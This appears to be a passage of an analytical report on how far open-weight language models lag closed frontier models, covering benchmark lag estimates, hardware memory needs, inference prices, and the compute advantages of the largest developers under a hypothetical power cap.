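| Epoch AI | ECI | 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
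| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | models of 2026 | 4–7 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking tasks | early 2026 | 5.7 |
| Mozilla (advocate), in Tom's Hardware | Curves fitted to METR's time horizons | to September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, at launch | May 2024 to December 2026 | roughly 2–6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues (consultancy) | Different benchmarks for each era | 2022 to 2026 | halves with each era |

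Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and measure how long an open-weight model took to pass the closed model that began each era. In the early scaling era, Meta's Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT introduced the GPT-3.5 series. In the reasoning era, an update of DeepSeek's R1 passed o1 after 8.5 months, and in the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

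### Different tests, different lags

The Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. In one such comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) applied a rule like Raschka's to another Artificial Analysis index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at about the same level | Lag (months) |
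|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding agents (Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |

(The two-month lag is calculated here from the release dates. GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7.)

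The lag is longest on the longest task, AISI's simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, matched a five-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best closed model at hacking. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that a leader's advantage lasts longer on long tasks.

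In April 2026, just before GLM-5.2 came out, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the biggest increases in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched earlier closed models, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the newer ones.

In July, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a set of 41 real browser vulnerabilities, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20. These early results show a wide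 gap in performance, but nobody can measure it in months until an open-weight model closes it.

Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its main index because weaker models seem to catch up once the best scores approach a test's maximum. These changes make it hard to compare results over time. In July, K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 on the index. In September, after the tests changed, it was nine points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The gap widened partly because of the new tests and partly because the newer Claude model is better, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

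The choice of tests affects the measured lag even for DeepSeek's R1, the best-known case of catching up. By Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, counting from the launch of OpenAI's o1-preview. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with its May 2025 update, which doubles the lag.

### Training for the test

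Training a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark can raise its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder on the public ones. Lambert writes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 drew many complaints about this problem. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

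Public benchmarks therefore probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Government tests are harder to train for, but they can make it look longer. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Measured capability also depends on how much computing a model is allowed per task. In the Lyptus study, one closed model could handle 3.1-hour hacking tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Testing with a small token budget could miss much of what both open-weight and closed models can do.

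### Which dates to compare

All these measurements start from the day a closed model became public, but its developer had it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Fable.

Such delays can add a lot to the lag. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, 175 days after Fable 5 had reached the same score. If the assumed delay of 114 days is right, Anthropic had finished training a model of at least that level 289 days (nine and a half months) before Ergo's release. That is the longest the gap could be, because Amazon probably also held its model for a while before release. The public release date is the right one for estimating how long after a launch others will have the same capability, but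 the date training ended matters more for measuring the leaders' head start.

The end date of the lag is also uncertain. Moonshot began offering K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so measuring to the service launch rather than the weights release would shorten the lag by up to 11 days.

People who use a model through a hosted service also don't need their own hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla's four-month figure compares only hosted models. In Mozilla's data, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top closed model, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. The lag is therefore longer than any of the headline figures for people who must run a model on their own machines.

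### Closing, widening or steady?

The most striking evidence that the gap is closing comes from Cloutier and colleagues, but it depends on three intervals whose starting points they chose. They start the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable. GPT-5.2 came out soon afterwards and did better on the paper's own benchmarks, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time falls from 8.5 months to 6, well short of halving.

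Mozilla's curves also suggest that the gap is closing. By its estimate, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about a year. However, a similar extrapolation has already failed. In mid-2026, Doubleword, a company that sells AI services, extended a straight line through past lags on an Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026 (*Prediction*, 2026). Raschka's measurement for that day put the lag at 93 days.

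The drop in AISI's estimate of the lag, from 6–10 months to 4–7, is better evidence that the gap is narrowing, because AISI ran both sets of tests. However, the newer estimate is based on only two models, and Epoch AI's cyber index showed a lag of 6–7 months in October, after the jump in closed models' abilities.

The case for a widening gap rests mostly on unreleased American models, which outsiders can't test. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, warned at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that the gap between China and the United States "may in fact be widening", because American companies have many models they have not released. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports his warning, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes the event. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that officials from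 Alibaba and Tencent were also pessimistic and said the Chinese industry lacked the resources to rival the American giants. Tang's warning is more credible because his company would benefit from the opposite impression, but he was comparing countries, not open and closed models.

Lambert, who calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates, thinks the gap is steady. He put it at about six months in February 2026 and expects it to stay between six and nine. Epoch AI's two averages, 3.5 and 4 months, fit this view. The second lies well inside the uncertainty of the first, and Epoch AI changed its method in between. Raschka's launch lags have no obvious direction either:

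| Model | Weights published | Lag at launch (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The data fit a roughly steady lag for released models, but the lag varies so much between releases that it could hide a slow trend in either direction. Mozilla's claim in July that open models are no longer playing catch-up goes too far. It cites a performance gap of only 3%, but a few points on an index can represent months of progress. K3 was three points behind Fable 5 that month and, by Raschka's count, about three months behind the frontier.

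### The same lag from different causes

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier stayed about the same while leading developers built much larger clusters, algorithms improved, and followers got more compute. The data include no period when efficiency improved but the largest clusters stopped growing, so there is no direct evidence of what a power cap would do.

It also doesn't show how followers kept up. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on Epoch AI's index. Meta had used at least as much training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama and 2.7 × 10^25 for Sonnet. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of its estimated training compute (Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative). Of the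 two results, only Moonshot's needed an explanation other than compute.

The earlier formula for the lag shows how many explanations would fit. It gave eleven months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute when both grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. That is longer than nearly all the measured lags. Any one of the following changes would bring it into or close to the measured range:

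- Distillation or copying cuts the compute the follower needs to 30%. The lag falls to 5.3 months.
- The follower has 30% of the leader's compute, not 10%. The lag falls to 5.8 months.
- Algorithms improve tenfold a year, the median catch-up rate that Ho and colleagues found. The lag falls to 7.5 months.

Epoch AI favours a simpler explanation. Its "weak guess" is that the lag has been steady because the ratio between the leaders' and followers' total compute has not changed much. But it lacks good data on total compute, and the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. Lambert finds it surprising that the leaders' margin is so small given their much greater resources, and suggests that diminishing returns to compute may be the reason.

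A power cap on the leaders would eventually delay followers who depend on the leaders' outputs, but not those who rely on their own compute and research. Either kind of follower could have a measured lag of six months.

### What to look for after a slowdown

A real slowdown in the growth of the largest clusters would help distinguish between the explanations. In an example with invented scores, the best closed model scores 160 and the best open-weight model 152 when the cap begins. Both had been gaining 12 points a year, so the lag was eight months. The cap halves the closed models' progress to 6 points a year.

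| What open-weight models do | Closed score after 1 year | Open score after 1 year | Lag after 1 year (months) | Months until an open model scores 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, for comparison | 172 | 164 | 8 | 12 |
| Speed up to 13 points a year | 166 | 165 | 2 | 11 |
| Keep gaining 12 points a year | 166 | 164 | 4 | 12 |
| Follow closed models at a fixed delay | 166 | 162 | 8 | 16 |
| Slow down as much as closed models | 166 | 158 | 14 | 24 |

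Only a speed-up in open-weight models would support the claim that a cap spreads capabilities sooner. If they kept their old pace, the lag would halve but nobody would get a capability any earlier, as in case B. If the lag stayed the same number of months, that would suggest that followers had depended on copying or distilling the leaders' models. If open-weight models slowed as much as closed ones, the leaders would keep their 8-point advantage and followers would take longer to gain those 8 points, as people who expect large developers to stay ahead would predict.

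Researchers would therefore need to compare the date when open-weight models reach a fixed score with a forecast made before the slowdown. The test would have to stay the same throughout, and developers should not be able to train for it. Researchers would also need to track how much compute open-weight developers had, since a better supply of chips in China could speed up their models even if the cap had no effect.

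The open-weight lag also depends on whether companies choose to publish their weights. Epoch AI observed in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta had backed away from open ones, though Meta still planned to offer open versions eventually. If the strongest companies behind the frontier stopped publishing their weights, the lag would grow even if those companies were catching up faster than before.

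Even then, a small effect would be hard to detect. In the example, the cap makes the capability arrive one month earlier, while Doubleword's forecast was off by about three months after half a year. Only a much larger acceleration, or one that lasted through several releases, would be distinguishable from the usual variation.

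## Who can run a capable open-weight model?

Anyone with enough disk space can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. The lags in the last section end when a developer publishes a model's weights. After that, the number of people who can use the model depends on how much memory it needs, how much it costs to rent a machine with enough memory, and how much computing each task takes.

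### The memory arithmetic

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the whole model in fast memory, with room to spare for the text it is working on:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would fill 5.6 terabytes (TB). Moonshot AI publishes the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, in which every 32 parameters also share an 8-bit scaling factor. That averages 0.53 bytes per parameter, or 1.49 TB in all. Tom's Hardware reports an actual size of about 1.56 TB, presumably because some parts of the model are stored at higher precision.

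An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so it would take 20 of them just to hold K3. Eight B200s, the usual number in one server, have 1,536 GB and fall just short. Eight of the newer B300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves 744 GB for working memory.

Most of the working memory goes to the attention cache, which grows with the length of the text. K3 accepts about a million tokens and has 93 layers with 96 attention heads each. If every head stored a key and a value for each token, each made of 128 16-bit numbers, the cache for a text of that length would take 4.8 TB, three times as much as the weights. K3 avoids this because only 24 layers keep a growing cache, and they store it in compressed form. If each of those layers stores 576 numbers per token, as DeepSeek-V3's do, the cache shrinks to 29 GB. The eight B300s could then hold the caches for about 25 such texts at once.

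The table applies the same 4.25 bits per parameter to some smaller models:

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Weights at 16 bits (GB) | Weights at 4 bits (GB) | A machine that holds the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 5,600 | 1,560 (as published) | server with eight B300s |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 120 | 5 | 240 | 64 | Apple desktop with 128 GB |
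| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 32 | 32 | 64 | 17 | gaming graphics card with 32 GB |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | phone with 8 GB |

### Why a mixture of experts still needs the memory

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does about a 27th of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all. But the next token can use a different 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, so all the experts have to be available.

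A user could keep the experts on a disk and read them as needed. K3 reads about 55 GB of parameters per token, and a fast consumer drive delivers around 7 GB a second, so each token would take about eight seconds. Eight B300s can read the same amount in about a thousandth of a second. From the drive, a 1,000-token answer would take over two hours, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take nine days. Keeping the most-used parts in memory would help somewhat.

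The design also favours hosts with many users. Chips work most efficiently when they load an expert once and apply it to many tokens, but each K3 expert handles only one token in 56. To give every expert 32 tokens at a time, a host would need about 1,800 conversations at once. This is probably one reason Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for production. Moonshot has not published a minimum, according to Northflank, a cloud company that helps customers deploy K3. The developers of vLLM, the free serving software, call for at least eight GB300 chips. Their figure is lower mainly because it is for running the model at all, while Moonshot's is for serving a lot of traffic.

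A 64-chip cluster is small by the standards of frontier developers. With servers and cooling, it would draw around 100 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of what a gigawatt site draws. At the $30 billion per gigawatt used earlier, it would cost about $3 million. Many companies and universities could pay that, but very few individuals could.

### Making models fit

The easiest way to shrink a model is to store it less precisely. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the energy per query by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and each halving of precision lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 49.0% at 4 bits. That was still slightly better than Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which needs about the same memory, so for a fixed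 amount of memory, a larger model at lower precision is usually the better choice.

Moonshot, K3's developer, has already used up most of this saving. It trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the start of post-training, so the model's published scores reflect any accuracy lost to rounding. To fit K3 on half as many chips, an outsider would have to reduce the weights to about two bits each. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say the loss of accuracy at that precision is still an open question.

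Changes to attention help with long texts but don't make the model's weights smaller. Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache a model reads for each token, but the machine still has to store all of it, so saving memory requires compressing the cache.

Small distilled models can run in much less memory than the models they are distilled from. At 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 needs 17 GB, compared with 356 GB for R1 itself. The distilled model was not far behind R1 in mathematics.

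### What people with less hardware give up

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) charts the best score on the Artificial Analysis index at each level of hardware. The best score is 52.6 on one server and 40 on one graphics processor, compared with about 63 for the top closed model, which gives the gaps of 10 and 23 points mentioned in the last section. K3 was three points behind the top model, so about 20 of the 23 points that the owner of a single processor gives up come from the hardware, and three come from using open weights.

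The one-server figure depends on whether K3 counts as a one-server model. Mozilla lists it with 64 or more chips, which rules it out. But Moonshot's page for K3 names a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible, and eight B300s would hold the model. If K3 counts, the best one-server model would be three points behind the frontier instead of ten, though the server would be very expensive and could serve few users at once. The meaning of "one graphics processor" varies just as much. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single B300 but needs at least 180 GB of memory, far more than any gaming card has.

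Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches gaming cards within a year. The original analysis, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, found that models running on one RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. According to the analysis, the real lag may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The result is also from 2025, and the best open-weight models have since grown much faster than the memory of gaming cards. People with such cards therefore depend on developers continuing to release small models as well as flagships.

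### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked how much everyday AI use could move from data centres to people's own machines. They ran more than 20 open-weight models with up to 20 billion active parameters on about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. Each question was a single exchange with no follow-up. Their measure is

intelligence per watt = average accuracy / average power draw

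The best local model and machine of each year improved as follows. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Model and machine | Questions answered correctly | Accuracy per watt | Implied power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 |

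Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, because the models answered 3.1 times as many questions correctly and the machines' power draw fell by a factor of 1.7. Accuracy can rise only by another factor of 1.4 before it reaches 100%, so further large gains on this measure would have to come mostly from lower power.

The paper's headline result is that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, meaning that at least one of the 20-odd models got each of those questions right. To match that, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask for each question. The best single model got 71.4% right. The standard for ChatGPT prompts was also fairly low. A local model passed if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, itself an open-weight model. By this standard gpt-oss-120B passed 89.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 81.9%, which suggests that the test is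 a poor measure of frontier ability.

Local models have become good at what most people ask, but they have barely improved on the problems for which someone would want a frontier model. About a sixth of a sample of reasoning questions were too difficult for any of the best local models of August 2025, and the success rate on these questions had risen only from 3.3% to 4.7% in two years.

Data centres also use electricity more efficiently than personal computers. When both chips ran the same models one question at a time, a B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max. Serving 64 questions together made the B200 a further 11 to 20 times as efficient, a gain that isn't available on a machine with one user. If these factors multiply, the data centre is 18 to 46 times as efficient overall.

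Even so, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that using local machines saved energy. They simulated a day of 80 million questions, sending the easy ones to small models on Apple desktops and the rest to a large model in a data centre. With a router that chose correctly 80% of the time, this used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model. Nearly all of the saving came from using smaller models. An operator could presumably save even more by running the small models in its own data centre, where it can batch the questions.

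### Falling prices, longer tasks

People who can't run a model themselves can rent access to it, and the price of a given capability has fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

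to the models that offered the best score for their price. Here β₂ gives the rate at which the price of a fixed score changes. It fell 5- to 10-fold a year. For the highest band of scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, it fell 31-fold, and for the lowest only 1.7-fold. Using open-weight models alone, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and removing the falling price of hardware, they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms.

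The cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose over the same period, because people moved to larger models that reason for longer. *The Harness Effect* (2026) treats this as the Jevons effect applied to tokens. If the price per token falls fivefold while a system uses eight times as many tokens, each task costs 60% more.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu estimated each model's capability from public benchmarks and found that list prices for a constant level of capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Almost all of the fall came in months when new models appeared, since developers seldom cut the price of existing ones. Prices did not fall from January to July 2026. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the main estimate dropped to 29% a year, with a range that included no decline.

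| Source | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | cheapest GPT-4-class model, per token | 45 months to 2026 | 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | best-value models at a fixed score, per benchmark run | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | models on sale at a fixed capability, per token | 2025–July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.1–2.4) |
| Zhu | the same, per completed task | 2025–July 2026 | not established |
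| Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu | best-value way to complete a task | since 2023 | 13-fold |

(Mozilla's annual rate is calculated from its total of about 60-fold.)

The disagreement is partly about which prices to count. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, as a price index should, while a small actor who wants one capability will look for the cheapest model that has it. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the prices of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. His data are also more recent, and prices may be falling more slowly than they did.

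The price per completed task matters most to users, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. His data include just 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, so he says he cannot use them to test that estimate. The data also don't show that the price per task has stopped falling.

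The number of tokens a task needs also depends on the user. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gave agents five programming tasks at different levels of thinking effort. On one task, agents given only the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With more structured descriptions, they succeeded 99.6% of the time overall. A skilled user can sometimes save computing by explaining the problem better, though there was less to gain on the other tasks.

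### Renting a model under a power cap

Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Developers use the marketplace OpenRouter to choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). One eight-chip server costs about $375,000 by the earlier arithmetic. The same money would buy 25 billion K3 output tokens from Moonshot at the launch price, so buying hardware makes sense only for heavy users or those who need privacy.

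Developers also face obstacles besides hardware. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a difficulty with open models, 26% named security and compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

Renting still depends on someone having spare chips and power. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscribers three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. K3's licence also limits who else can host the model, since paid hosts with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model.

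A power cap on the largest sites would not apply to a desktop, a single server or a 64-chip cluster. But if frontier developers ran short of capacity, some of their customers would switch to open-weight models running at smaller sites. This demand would raise rental prices at those sites, making hosted access more expensive for small users.

A power cap could also change which models developers build. A developer short of power wants to use fewer joules per token and may not mind using more memory. Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek raised the active parameters by about a third but the total by a factor of 2.4, so the memory needed grew much faster than the arithmetic per token. More designs like that would save power in large data centres but make flagship models even harder to run on small machines. Small distilled models also save power, and they would run on a desktop if developers published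 them. It is hard to say which kind a cap would encourage more, but only the small models would increase the number of people who can run a good model themselves.

The advantage of large sites is greatest on tasks that need long reasoning or many attempts. Suppose each attempt takes 100,000 tokens and a user needs a thousand attempts to get one success. A desktop producing 50 tokens a second would take 23 days. At K3's launch price, the output would cost $1,500 from a hosted service, which could run many of the attempts at once. An individual can afford that occasionally, but a company that wants to do it all day for thousands of problems needs a data centre. Under a power cap, the developers that already had the power would be best placed to run these workloads.

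## What advantages would the largest developers keep under a power cap?

A power cap would stop the largest developers from adding much compute, but they would keep the compute they already have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. People who expect such companies to stay ahead argue that compute produced most of their lead and is also used to run the experiments that produce better methods. The companies can keep those methods and their best models to themselves. A cap would weaken some of these advantages and strengthen others, and only some of them affect when followers get a capability.

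### How much of a lead comes from compute?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tries to separate compute from technique. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and uses their scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, in a regression:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

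The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score nears 100%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The company effect is the "secret sauce", and the model effect is what remains.

Ten times the training compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69% or from 80% to 90%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The period effect for the final nine months is 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

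Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The paper's main estimate is that differences between companies explain 14–18%, though they explain up to 34% within some groups of major developers' models. Nearly half of the variation comes from individual models, and even one company's models can differ 40-fold in how efficiently they use compute.

The balance differs between the best models and the smallest ones. This table breaks down two changes in log-odds over the period. One is the rise from Llama 2 70B, the best early model, to GPT-4.5. The other is the difference between the first model from a major developer to score 15% and the smallest one that later did so.

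| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technology | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The contributions do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Extra compute more than accounted for the improvement at the frontier. Away from the frontier, shared progress and companies' own technology together made up for a 50-fold cut in compute.

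The frontier result relies on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations, forty times Ostrovsky's figure for recent frontier models. If it took only 10^26, compute would have contributed 1.7 points, still two thirds of the gain. Scale also dominates when the study drops all models with outside compute estimates. However, the study leaves out reasoning models, and adding the ten in its data makes frontier progress depend less on scale.

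There is less evidence that the leaders have better secrets than everyone else. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest company effects, equivalent to about 60 times the compute of a typical small developer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's effects are about tenfold and ninefold, but they are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The study counts teacher models as company technology, so part of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation.

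A cap would remove the leaders' main source of improvement, which is rapid growth in compute. At 1.4-fold growth a year, compute would add only about 0.12 to the log-odds each year, far less than the progress that leaders and followers share. According to the study, frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate. The leaders would keep their existing compute lead, and how long it stays valuable depends on the returns to compute discussed earlier.

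### Most research compute goes to experiments

Compute also helps developers find out what works. Before the final training run, they test ideas on models of several sizes, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much this costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of the models each company released. The dollar amounts in the last two columns follow from the paper's percentages.

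| Company and period | Research compute ($ million) | Share for final runs | Final runs ($ million) | Everything else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 | 4,520 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% | 27 | 189 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | 32 | 109 |

OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs but 41 times as much on everything else. Comparing only the training compute of finished models therefore understates OpenAI's advantage in research.

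The figures are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume chip rental prices and how fully each company used its chips. The figures also measure spending, not computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

A follower that knows what has worked for the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

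A cap would weaken this advantage. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and about half of it went to research in 2025. Under a cap, its experiments could grow only 1.4-fold a year unless it diverted power from customers. If MiniMax doubled its experiments every year, the 41-fold difference would shrink to 14-fold in three years. The smaller difference would not give MiniMax any capability sooner, however, and MiniMax would have fewer of OpenAI's discoveries to copy.

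### Making up for a tenfold shortage

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether developers with far less compute than the leaders could compensate by innovating faster, replicating the leaders' innovations or using the leaders' models. The paper judges each approach by whether it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot, because a gain that everyone shares doesn't narrow the gap.

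The largest developers can test more ideas than their followers, and some methods work better at their scale. They also pay more, with a junior researcher earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, roughly twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI concedes that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, but still expects the companies with the most compute to innovate faster. Followers have one advantage in finding new methods. A shortage of compute may push them towards risky ideas that could save a great deal of it, while the largest developers have more to lose if such an idea fails in a huge training run. A power cap would remove part of this advantage by giving the largest developers a stronger reason to look for savings too.

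Developers can copy each other's advances quickly. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. But leaders can copy followers just as easily. To indicate how much companies gain from each other's research, Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2–3%. That isn't directly comparable with compute, but it gives little reason to think that copying can replace nine tenths of a developer's chips.

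A cap would make replication more effective because the leader would advance less while a follower copied its methods. A follower needs about three months to train a model with a new method. At the rates used earlier, the leader's effective compute would grow 1.4-fold in that time under a cap, compared with 1.9-fold without one.

Using the leaders' models is the only approach that Epoch AI thinks clearly favours followers. It probably gives them a several-fold saving, but not a tenfold one (see the section on distillation). It is also the easiest approach for leaders to block, because they can choose not to offer the model.

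Epoch AI asks who can compete at the frontier, and its test suits that question. The test is too strict for judging proliferation, because an efficiency gain that everyone shares still lets followers reach each capability sooner.

### Advantages that would grow

If nobody could build new large sites, existing ones would become more valuable. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta, which own data centres and develop models, would be in the safest position. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and would probably have to pay more when their contracts ended.

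The largest developers could keep growing for a while by renting a larger share of the existing supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Combined with the explorer's figures, this implies that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together used between a third and a half. Even if they rented all the rest, their combined compute would only double or triple, which is less than OpenAI's fourfold growth in 2025.

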